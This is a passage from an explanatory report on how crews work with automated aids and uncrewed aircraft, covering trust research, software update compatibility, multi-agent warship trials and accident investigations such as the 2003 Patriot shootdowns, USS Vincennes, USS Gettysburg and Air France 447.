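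| Record from similar situations | That it stayed outside closed airspace on 18 of 20 patrols | Which way it will turn |

Simulation is the most direct way to predict the path, as long as the simulator runs the aircraft's software and gives it the closure in the same form. The crew should run it several times, perhaps with different winds. The other methods can help the crew choose what to simulate. For instance, an error rule about late closures is a reason to announce the simulated closure in mid-flight. If there is no time to predict the path, the crew can send the aircraft a route around the corner.

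### When an update breaks the crew's expectations

What a crew has learned about a machine may not hold after the machine is updated. Suppose an aircraft mislabels 100 of 1,000 contacts, all of them over a strait. The crew knows this, so it checks every label there and catches every error. An update then fixes those errors but introduces 50 new ones over open water. If the crew keeps checking only the strait, it will miss all 50, even though the aircraft now makes half as many errors.

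Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with online workers playing a game. An AI labelled objects as defective or not, and players could either accept its label or give up the reward to get a correct answer. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time at first, and its errors followed a rule that players could discover, such as failing on blue squares.

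Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85 per cent. For one group, the errors still followed the same rule. For a second group, the update only removed errors, so the AI might now fail only on small blue squares. For a third, it introduced errors on objects the AI had previously labelled correctly. Players in the third group scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate AI, because they had to relearn when the AI made errors. Updates that introduced no new errors improved scores.

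Before the update, a player who accepted every label would earn nothing on average, while one who knew exactly when the AI failed would earn 3.2 cents an object (0.8 × 4). After the update, a player who accepted every label from the more accurate AI would still earn only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). The players had to predict only the AI's success, meaning whether its label was right. An update that changed an aircraft's movements could also make predictions of its actions wrong without changing its success rate.

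Bansal and colleagues measure the *compatibility* of an update as

cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right.

They trained programs to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data made every program more accurate, but compatibility was only 40 to 76 per cent. At the lowest value, the new version failed on 60 per cent of the cases that the old one had got right. Real updates may change less, because developers rarely start from so few examples. But high compatibility isn't enough to protect a crew. The update that moved the aircraft's errors from the strait to open water has a compatibility of 94 per cent (850 ÷ 900), and it still makes all the crew's checks ineffective.

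Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training for errors on cases the old version got right. Bansal and colleagues found that a moderate penalty made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, while a heavy one could reduce accuracy substantially. A navy could also run both versions on the same simulated missions before installing an update. If the old software went around the closed corner and the new software cuts across the patrol area, the crew should find out before the next flight.

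## Simulated missions with several machines or several crew members

Most experiments so far have paired one person with one machine. A watch officer might instead supervise four aircraft and share the watch with other officers. The officer must divide attention among the aircraft, and a fault in one may change how much the officer trusts the others. A colleague can catch what the officer misses, but each may assume the other is checking.

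### More decisions than a person can check

Suppose checking a label properly takes 15 seconds. If one aircraft sends two labels a minute, the officer can check both and have half of each minute left for other work. Four such aircraft send eight labels a minute, and the officer can check only four of them, even with no other work to do. In the takeover rule, *h* rises because every check means neglecting another contact, and *t* falls because a doubtful label may wait in a queue before the officer sees it.

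People also understand less of what is going on when they are busy. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that the situation awareness of people operating uncrewed vehicles on an inspection task fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose.

Training can make each check quicker and more accurate. Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, tested this with 40 French military aircrew with an average age of about 24. Each flew a 15-minute low-level route in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds, a cockpit display showed a target proposed by a teamed drone, a reference point, and a sentence describing where the target lay relative to that point. Half of the sentences were correct, and participants had ten seconds to judge each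 one.

After the first flight, 18 of the aircrew spent 45 minutes at an ordinary computer practising 160 such judgements. After each one, they learned whether they had been right and saw a compass lined up with the picture to help them understand why. The other 22 had no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours after the first flight.

| Group | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
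|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 48% | 25% | 7.5 s | 6.0 s |
| Untrained | 51% | 43% | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |

The gain is large for such a short course, and it carried over from a desk to a simulated cockpit. The first column is just as important because it shows that, before training, these aircrew did no better than guessing when they checked the drones' proposals while flying. Guessing would give 50 per cent errors. At that error rate, requiring a person to approve every target would have added almost no protection.

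Even the trained aircrew would often be wrong when they rejected proposals from a good machine. Suppose 900 of 1,000 proposals are right, and a person judges 75 per cent of both right and wrong proposals correctly. That person will reject 75 of the 100 wrong proposals but also 225 of the right ones, so only a quarter of the rejections will be justified. A rejection would therefore be a good reason to check the proposal again, but a weak reason to cancel the attack.

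The shorter response times matter most when proposals arrive quickly. If four drones each sent a proposal every 30 seconds, the trained group would have needed the whole of every minute to answer them before its course, and 48 seconds afterwards. Participants' workload ratings fell by similar amounts with and without training, so a commander who relied on them would not have noticed the improvement. Hurault and colleagues tested only one kind of spatial judgement, on which the trained group had practised, so the course may not help aircrew judge whether a target is hostile.

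### When distrust spreads from one machine to others

People who work with several aids can judge each by its own record, which researchers call *component-specific trust*. Or they can treat the aids as one unit, so that errors by one lower their trust in all. This is *system-wide trust*, and the resulting loss of trust in the reliable aids is called contagion or the *pull-down effect*.

Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found a pull-down effect, in which one unreliable aid makes people depend less on the reliable ones. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, asked participants to monitor eight gauges, each with its own automated aid. One aid was 70 per cent reliable and the other seven were perfect. Both false alarms and misses by the unreliable aid made participants depend less on the perfect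 ones. False alarms had the larger effect, both on how participants responded to alerts and on how far they trusted an aid's silence to mean that nothing was wrong. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) also found the effect, and it was stronger in people who felt more negative when automated devices failed.

The effect was a mistake in the gauge experiment because the seven other aids never failed, but it could sometimes be justified on a warship. Four aircraft that run the same software may share a flaw, so a wrong label from one is a reason to doubt all four.

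Suppose each aircraft is normally right about 90 per cent of small boats, and one of them labels a fishing boat hostile. If the cause is a damaged camera, the other three are still right 90 per cent of the time. If the cause is a flaw in the shared software, they are right about only half of such boats. With *c* as the chance of a shared flaw, the officer should expect the other aircraft to be right with probability

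0.9(1 − *c*) + 0.5*c* = 0.9 − 0.4*c*.

The officer in the earlier example, who takes over below 0.75, should therefore start overruling the other aircraft on such boats once *c* is above about 0.38. The officer has no reason to distrust their airliner labels unless the flaw affects those too. To judge this, the officer needs to know what the aircraft have in common, which a display of four separate confidence figures does not show.

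### Thirteen fighter pilots with four aircraft each

The gauge experiments used simple tasks, and much of this research relied on students, so Lyons, Mator and colleagues tested experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Dolan (2024) describes the results in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Mator and Piper describe the design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, written during data collection.

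Thirteen active and retired US pilots, with experience of aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, each flew six missions with four simulated collaborative combat aircraft. In four missions, one of the uncrewed aircraft lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. In the other two, all four flew without faults. Pilots had 20 seconds to report the fault, after which an air battle manager told them about it over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one aircraft to strike an important ground target, and rated trust and workload for the aircraft.

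Each pilot judged 24 aircraft, of which four were faulty, 12 were sound but flew beside a faulty one, and eight were from missions without a fault. The pilots distinguished the faulty aircraft from the sound ones, and their trust in sound aircraft was not significantly lower when a faulty one flew alongside. Faulty aircraft took more mental effort, and pilots reported less workload with aircraft they trusted more.

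The researchers also varied whether the four aircraft were of the same type. In some missions all were called "SNAKE" or all "LION", and in others there were two of each, with hints that their abilities differed. The mix did not significantly affect the pilots' trust. Lyons suggested that the mission may have given pilots too little reason to care about the types. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fight's On!* (2025) describes a later study that made the differences matter more. Pilots flew one 45-minute mission with four differently configured aircraft, and another with four that started identical and diverged during the mission.

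The study cannot show that expertise protects pilots from the pull-down effect, because no students flew the same missions. The fault was also much milder than in the gauge experiments, where one aid was wrong 30 per cent of the time. A brief lag that corrects itself is little evidence of whether an aircraft can hit a target, and even less evidence about the aircraft beside it. The battle manager also made sure that every pilot learned of the fault, which would not happen with a silent failure.

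The sample was also small, at 13 pilots. A simple comparison of their ratings under two conditions has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust. Lyons called for replication in other settings. The result is still good evidence that the pull-down effect is not inevitable and that findings from gauge tasks may not apply directly to a cockpit.

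The pilots could see which aircraft had lagged. This is harder in a swarm, because each machine adjusts its movement to its neighbours and a fault spreads through the formation. In *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), participants watched a simulated swarm in which one drone had failed. In one part of the study, 51 per cent correctly identified the group containing the failed drone, but only 11 per cent directly identified the drone itself. People cannot have component-specific trust if they don't know which component is at fault. In the same study, software that limited a failed drone's influence on its neighbours kept the swarm closer to its intended path and restored participants' trust.

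### One confidence score from four aircraft

Software can combine four assessments into one score so that the officer doesn't have to compare them. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested how people respond when such a score is wrong. Their 28 participants sat in an F-16 simulator with a tablet for directing four uncrewed aircraft. Half were military pilots with an average of about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience.

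Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes against enemy air defences. Each mission had five radar sources, some real targets and some decoys. The tablet showed a score from 0 to 100 per cent for each source, based on the combined sensor data of the four aircraft. Participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack, but could check it against each aircraft's own sensor data. After attacking a source or dismissing it as a decoy, they learned whether they had been right. In two missions, some nearby fishing boats turned hostile, and participants had to stay out of their detection range.

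Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 during each mission. Trust averaged 3.8 in the two missions where the scores were right throughout or only at first, and 2.4 in the two where they were wrong throughout or only at first. Participants also followed more recommendations and classified more sources correctly in the missions where the scores started out right.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that accuracy at the start of a mission anchored trust, and that later changes in accuracy made no significant difference. That would be a serious problem for a crew whose aircraft worked well for an hour and then entered a situation it was not trained for. The strength of the evidence depends on the order of right and wrong scores, and the paper gives two versions of that order.

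| Mission | Scores according to the text | Scores according to the design table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 wrong, then 2 right | 3 wrong, then 2 right |
| 2 | all right | all right |
| 3 | 3 right, then 2 wrong | all wrong |
| 4 | all wrong | 2 right, then 3 wrong |

If the text is correct, trust may have followed the majority of the scores, since most of the scores were right in the mission that started well. The table is unlikely to be correct as it stands, because participants trusted the system highly in mission 3. But if its only error is that the last two missions are swapped, the evidence that first impressions affect trust is much stronger. Missions 1 and 3 would then each have had two right scores and three wrong ones, and participants would have trusted the system more when the right ones came first.

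Being able to open each aircraft's data is important because a combined score can hide a disagreement. If the software took a simple average, four aircraft at 85 per cent would produce the same score as three at 99 and one at 43. The aircraft at 43 might be the only one with a clear view of the source. A display could show the lowest score beside the average, so that the officer would know which cases are worth opening.

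Participants in this experiment also had a great advantage over a real crew, because they soon learned whether each score had been right. An officer without this feedback would have less reason to lose trust in a bad system, or to regain it when the system improves.

### Ten agents on a simulated warship

A crew may also work with machines that do different jobs. In its Intelligent Ship project, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) connected programs for navigation, engineering, planning and air defence, and asked naval officers to work with them. *Intelligent Ship Phase 2* (Cooke and Tate, 2023) describes the project's second phase, in which companies developed ten such programs. One turned written naval orders into data that other programs could search. Another predicted an enemy's next move, and a third recommended which battle damage to repair first. Dstl added an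 existing program that assessed threats and proposed which weapons to use.

The team held four evaluation events in a laboratory that reproduced a ship's operations room. Dstl's military advisers took the roles of commanding officer, officer of the watch, marine engineer and two warfare officers, each using one to three agents. In the scenario, a hostile force blockaded a narrow waterway, which the team represented with data and models of the English Channel. In the early events, the team ran whole phases of the mission, but it later switched to scenes of about 30 minutes, which were easier to restart after a technical fault.

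One of the ten agents, CIAO, learned from reward signals what to recommend when other agents gave conflicting advice. For example, the threat agent may recommend turning the ship to give a weapon a clear line of fire, while the navigation agent recommends holding course to avoid a collision. The project demonstrated arbitration between these two agents but could not test it widely, because most areas of work had only one agent and so produced no competing recommendations. The project therefore provides little evidence about how often CIAO chose the better option.

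At the final event, officers worked through some scenes with the agents connected to one another and others with them as separate aids. Connecting the agents made the officers feel less rushed and may have reduced their mental effort. But it also appeared to lower their situation awareness in the planning and transit scenes and their general willingness to trust automation. A likely reason is that officers learn what a recommendation contains when they carry it from one agent to another, but may never see it when the agents exchange it directly.

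Cooke and Tate call these results only indicative. Few officers took part, and because they used the connected version first, they may have understood the later scenes better simply from having more practice.

A more practical problem in the first two events was that many automatic processes gave little confirmation, so officers kept asking one another aloud whether the system was doing what they had asked. Tate and Cooke report that officers' trust and situation awareness suffered when they could not tell whether an agent had no answer or was still calculating one. An officer should perhaps wait for an agent that needs five more seconds, but should decide at once if the agent has no answer, because waiting even 20 seconds would use up a third of the watch officer's minute.

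A confidence figure does not show this kind of doubt, because the agent has not yet produced a judgement. A short status message, such as "calculating, ten seconds left" or "no recommendation, radar data missing", would resolve it. The team built a display for monitoring the agents, but the laboratory's servers could not run the display and the agents together during the final event, so the officers never tested it in the scenario.

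The project also examined how predictable the simulated ship would be to an enemy. An agent called Blue Mirror watched the ship's movements and predicted its course accurately, doing better than a method that assumed the ship would do what it had done most often before. The ship was probably predictable because its navigation program followed the international rules for avoiding collisions. Regular behaviour helps a crew foresee what the ship will do, but it could help an attacker just as much. A navy may therefore want a machine to announce its plans to the crew, so that they don't have to rely on habits that anyone can observe.

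The simulated data were clean, so the project did not show how the agents or officers would cope with noisy or missing sensor readings. The officers were experienced at sea but had very little practice with the agents, whose displays also varied in style and quality, so some of their frustration may have come from unfamiliar screens. The project is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong when engineers connect many agents than of whether such a ship would fight better than an ordinary one. In response to these problems, researchers in the third phase designed an air-defence team around both its people and its agents from the beginning.

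### A baseline for an aid that estimates its own reliability

*Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026) reports how well people do without Cognitive Shadow, which provides a baseline for testing whether the program helps. Cognitive Shadow learns from experts' past decisions and recommends what the expert would probably do. A second model learns where the first one goes wrong and estimates how reliable it is in the current situation. None of the participants used the program, so the study does not show whether its reliability estimates are accurate or useful.

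The 35 participants, most of them students, watched 30 vessels on a map in 12-minute scenarios. They counted how many of each vessel's seven features were suspicious (a switched-off tracking transmitter, for example) and classified the vessel as friendly if there were two or fewer, uncertain if there were three or four, and suspect if there were five or more. The features changed twice during each scenario, so checking all 30 vessels in each of the three periods would have allowed only eight seconds per check.

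Participants classified about 81 per cent of the vessels correctly. When they were wrong, they tended to choose the less threatening label. In the three main scenarios, they recognised at least 95 per cent of friendly vessels but only 60 to 75 per cent of suspect ones. When they called a vessel suspect, they were right at least 93 per cent of the time. They answered only 59 to 67 per cent of true-or-false questions about the situation correctly, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were also somewhat overconfident in their answers.

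This leaves plenty of room for an aid to help, but a program that learns from people could also learn their errors. If Cognitive Shadow learned from these participants, it could call suspect vessels uncertain too. The second model could detect this only by comparing the program's advice with the vessels' true classes, because a comparison with the participants' own choices would count a shared mistake as agreement. The task also had an exact rule that a simple program could apply without error, so it tests attention and memory more than the judgement a watch officer needs when the evidence conflicts.

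### Whether two people catch more errors than one

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second officer protects against a machine's mistakes in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). They distinguished *omission errors*, in which people miss a problem because the automation does not report it, from *commission errors*, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the automation despite contrary evidence. For example, an officer makes an omission error by overlooking a missile that the aircraft has not flagged, and a commission error by accepting the label "hostile" while the display shows an airliner's transponder signal.

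Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how the 144 students worked as 48 individuals and 48 pairs on a computer task that resembled flying. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. In the pairs, one person flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped to watch for events and solved multiplication problems.

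On average, participants made 1.85 of the six possible omission errors and 3.25 of the six possible commission errors. Pairs did no better than individuals. If each member of a pair had watched as carefully as a person alone, and their lapses had been independent, a pair would have missed about 0.6 of the six events (6 × 0.31²). With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment should have detected an improvement of that size.

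One explanation is *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. Suppose an officer working alone checks 60 per cent of an aircraft's labels. If two officers each check only 35 per cent because they expect the other to check too, and they choose their labels independently, together they will check about 58 per cent (1 − 0.65²), slightly less than one officer would check alone. The multiplication problems may also have distracted the second person. That person also had to persuade the first to act, because only the first could press the buttons.

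The pairs also shared the same aid, so both people could miss an event that it failed to announce. In an earlier experiment in the same report, students with an aid missed an average of 2.4 of six events that it failed to announce, while students without one missed 0.2. The aid still raised the overall rate of correct responses from about 84 to 89 in 100, because it was usually right.

Skitka also tested three ways of making people check. Neither telling participants that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "verify" to each message significantly reduced errors. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors. This is probably because people can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid misses.

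A parallel NASA study found the same kinds of error among professional pilots flying in pairs. It did not include pilots flying alone, so it does not show whether pairs make fewer of these errors than single pilots.

*TIP* (2023) examined how people influence each other's trust in drones. Pairs of people searched for threats with two drones. Each person worked with one drone, assigned at random for each session, then rated their trust in both drones and in their partner. In the study's model, a person's trust in a drone depends on both their own experience and their partner's. Sharing experience is useful when the partner has seen a fault. But if one officer trusts an aircraft only because a colleague does, the ship has only one independent judgment of that aircraft.

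A navy could make the second opinion more independent by giving the two officers different evidence. One could start from the aircraft's label, while the other judges the contact from the radar track and the civil flight schedule before seeing the label. They would then compare answers, and if they disagreed, they would know what to check in the rest of their minute. This takes more work than showing both officers the same screen, so the crew's working agreements would have to reserve it for contacts where a mistake could kill people, and name the officer responsible for each check.

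## What accident investigations show

Researchers can plant a fault in a simulator and count how many people catch it, but only accident investigations study crews who were protecting real lives. The best investigations compare what the machine recorded with what the crew believed, second by second.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Automatic mode can handle ballistic missiles that are too fast for people to deal with step by step. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed the three people aboard.

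The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they chose to do so.

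Both pieces of evidence were weaker than they looked. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, while the inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq. The reply was missing because the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit might not display. The airmen had a procedure for flying home without that equipment, but to use it they had to know that the equipment had failed. Neither the crew on the ground nor the crew in the air was alerted to the failure it faced.

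A missing reply was also poor evidence of an enemy because there were so many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and only nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. If identification equipment had failed on one flight in 1,000, 41 friendly flights would have been unable to reply, and about 82 per cent of silent tracks (41 out of 50) would have been friendly. The real failure rate may have been higher, since the board found that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises.

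Because of the same imbalance, the Patriot's rate of friendly fire looks very different when measured per flight than per engagement. It shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,500 flights, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft.

The Patriot crew was poorly prepared to doubt the system's label. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats instead of false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The British inquiry judged that a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the flight path changed if they had waited, though waiting was risky because a real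 missile could have killed them. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before anything fired. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution contributed to the next accident. In April, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track while the batteries were still in automatic mode. An officer at the battalion command post told them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. In automatic mode, the system needed only a ready launcher to fire, so the first one available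 fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

The officer wrongly believed there was a missile, but the fatal mistake was misjudging what the Patriot would do next. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. A display reading "will fire when ready" might have prevented the launch even if everyone still believed the missile was real.

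An earlier account, The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), describes a different error. It reports that Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. In both accounts, three groups of people missed the error, which suggests that their judgements were less independent than a commander might have hoped.

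The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its approval, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again during the invasion. The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less confident that this is enough and argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's labels, but Hawley reports that similar errors still occur in tests when events don't follow the script. Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992 and so has some stake in this explanation. But the British inquiry also listed training and firing doctrine among the causes.

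### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

Fifteen years earlier, a crew with full control over the decision to fire had made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas for Dubai with about 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft accurately, but the crew had to work out what type they were. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

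The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when its radar detected the airliner, 47 nautical miles away, at about 06:47 GMT. Standing orders required operators to label any aircraft leaving Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so the contact was labeled a threat before anyone examined it. Three minutes later, an operator saw a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters used and announced a possible F-14. Another operator typed "F-14" next to the contact on the large shared screen, which added the guess to the tactical picture everyone was using.

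The airliner had never sent that code, only one that both civil and military aircraft can send. The identification equipment did not automatically follow the selected aircraft, so it stayed aimed at the airport, where the operator had pointed it, for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day could have let a reply from a military aircraft on the ground reach the ship, and the operator would then have seen it as the airliner's.

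The captain got permission to fire at 20 miles, but held fire when the contact reached that distance. The ranges and altitudes he heard were correct until the contact was about 15 miles away. Then an operator began reporting that it was descending. About 20 to 30 seconds later, at 06:54:05, the captain turned the firing key, and the first missile hit 38 seconds after that.

The tapes show that the airliner climbed throughout. The table compares them with what three operators remembered.

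| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude an operator remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 ft | 10,300 ft |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 ft | 7,700 ft |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 ft | 7,800 ft |

Several operators did remember altitudes close to the recorded ones for the earlier minutes. Investigators traced one memory of 7,800 feet to a moment 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was at that altitude and falling into the sea.

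Investigators could not fully explain the reports of a descent. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit that expectation. The operator might also have read out the shrinking distance, and others mistook the distance for altitude.

A reused track number is another possible clue to why the Vincennes crew got the airliner's speed wrong. The ship first gave the airliner the number 4474, then switched to 4131 to match the USS Sides, a nearby frigate. A British warship later used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes called up that number for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later gave the airliner's speed as about 445 knots, but it was about 380. Investigators found that the two aircraft never shared a number at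 the same time, but someone could still have looked up the old one. The similar speeds may also be a coincidence.

Checking the altitude would have taken a few seconds. The console directly in front of the captain's adviser on air threats showed the correct figure, but the adviser passed on the spoken reports without looking at it. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain was watching the gunboats and relied on the adviser. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed.

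Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if the ship's system had been his only source of information. The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not decide the matter. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the ship faced an unidentified aircraft that was approaching, ignoring warnings and still low enough to attack.

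Crowe is right that an attacker can climb and send a civil code, so the tapes would not have proved that the contact was an airliner. But a steady climb was one of the few signs against an attack, and the crew turned it into a sign of one. Several people in the control room had also consulted the civil flight schedule, which did not help because the flight was 27 minutes late. The watch officer assessing an uncrewed aircraft's "hostile" label could be misled in the same way by treating a schedule as more than a list of likely times.

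The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, interpreted the same contact differently. Two of its operators thought it was a commercial flight and remembered telling their superior, who did not recall hearing it. Their captain judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to the Sides, which made the decision easier than it was on the Vincennes. An officer on the Vincennes also called out "possible" commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it.

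### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, fired at aircraft from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. The group had been defending itself against missiles and drones launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew mistook an F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The US Navy released its investigation a year later.

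The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 that was descending towards the carrier Harry S. Truman, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The pilot saw the missile rise from the sea. Another missile narrowly missed a second F/A-18, and the cruiser targeted a third jet but did not fire. No one was seriously hurt. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy has a code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", but commanders saw what was happening too late for it to help.

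Faults in the ship's identification equipment contributed to the mistake, according to Militarnyi. The crew also failed to carry out checks meant to prevent friendly fire, and either did not hear or did not act on calls to cease fire. Investigators said the captain had low situation awareness. According to Janes, the Navy found that the ship and the rest of the group had not trained together enough, and that the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly to stop a colleague's mistake.

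Airlines created crew resource management to solve this problem. In the Gettysburg case, the people who knew where the friendly jets were belonged to the same group as the ship that fired, unlike the Tornado's crew. Machine error and human error can't be separated in this case, because the equipment was faulty and the people who might have corrected it did not.

### Air France 447

The crews in the three military cases had to decide whether to destroy something, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had to take over an aircraft because its automation no longer had reliable data. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board on 1 June 2009. France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

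Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and at 02:10:05 GMT the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a narrow sense, the automation worked well, because it detected inconsistent readings and gave up control. But it gave the two co-pilots no direct message that the airspeed was unreliable, and the captain was resting outside the cockpit.

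Before the handover, the aircraft had been in steady cruise. The safest response was to hold the nose angle and engine power at known settings until the readings recovered, which they did within about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The simple takeover rule doesn't account for cases like this, in which a person takes control and makes the situation worse.

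The stall warning then became misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but later stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computer rejected the data the warning depended on. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the data became valid again and the warning returned. The correct response therefore seemed to cause the problem that a wrong one had fixed. The BEA found that the crew never recognised the stall.

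The pilots had several alarms, but they also needed to know which readings had failed, which still worked and what the aircraft would no longer do for them. A handover request that included this would take longer to read, but they had time in level cruise.

### What recurs and what differs

Several of these crews had to interpret a missing signal. The Patriot crew took a missing reply as evidence of a missile. The captain of the Vincennes noted that the contact was not using radar, but knew that an F-14 could attack with its radar off. The captain of the Sides took the lack of radar as a sign that the aircraft was harmless. The contact also did not respond to radio warnings, although Fogarty pointed out that nobody can know whether an aircraft has heard a warning unless it replies or turns away. On Air France 447, the stall warning was silent only because the computer had rejected its data.

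A missing reply is weak evidence of an enemy when friendly forces often fail to reply too, as with the "unknown" reading on a soldier's identification device. A machine could help by showing why information is missing, for example "no reply received" or "stall data invalid".

Correct information was also close to the decision-maker in most of these cases. The Patriot's headquarters had a wider air picture, the Vincennes adviser had the altitude on a console, and the Air France pilots had working instruments that showed the aircraft falling. A confidence figure beside the label would not have shown them any of this. For Aegis, Crowe proposed the more specific remedy of showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen.

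The crews erred in different ways. The Patriot crew relied too much on the machine, the Vincennes crew relied on it too little, and the Air France pilots took over a flight that needed almost no action. A rule that always favours people was already in force on the Vincennes and did not help, and one that always favours machines would not have saved the Tornado. It makes more sense to decide how far to trust the machine on each type of question. A watch officer should usually accept its measurement of whether a contact is climbing, but be more sceptical of its identification of the contact.

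Corrections made after one accident can also contribute to the next. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the US frigate Stark in 1987, the Navy made clear to commanders that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark attack among the reasons the Vincennes captain fired. Likewise, the standby order that followed the Tornado's loss created the conditions for the misunderstanding that killed the F/A-18 pilot.

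### Hindsight and missing successes

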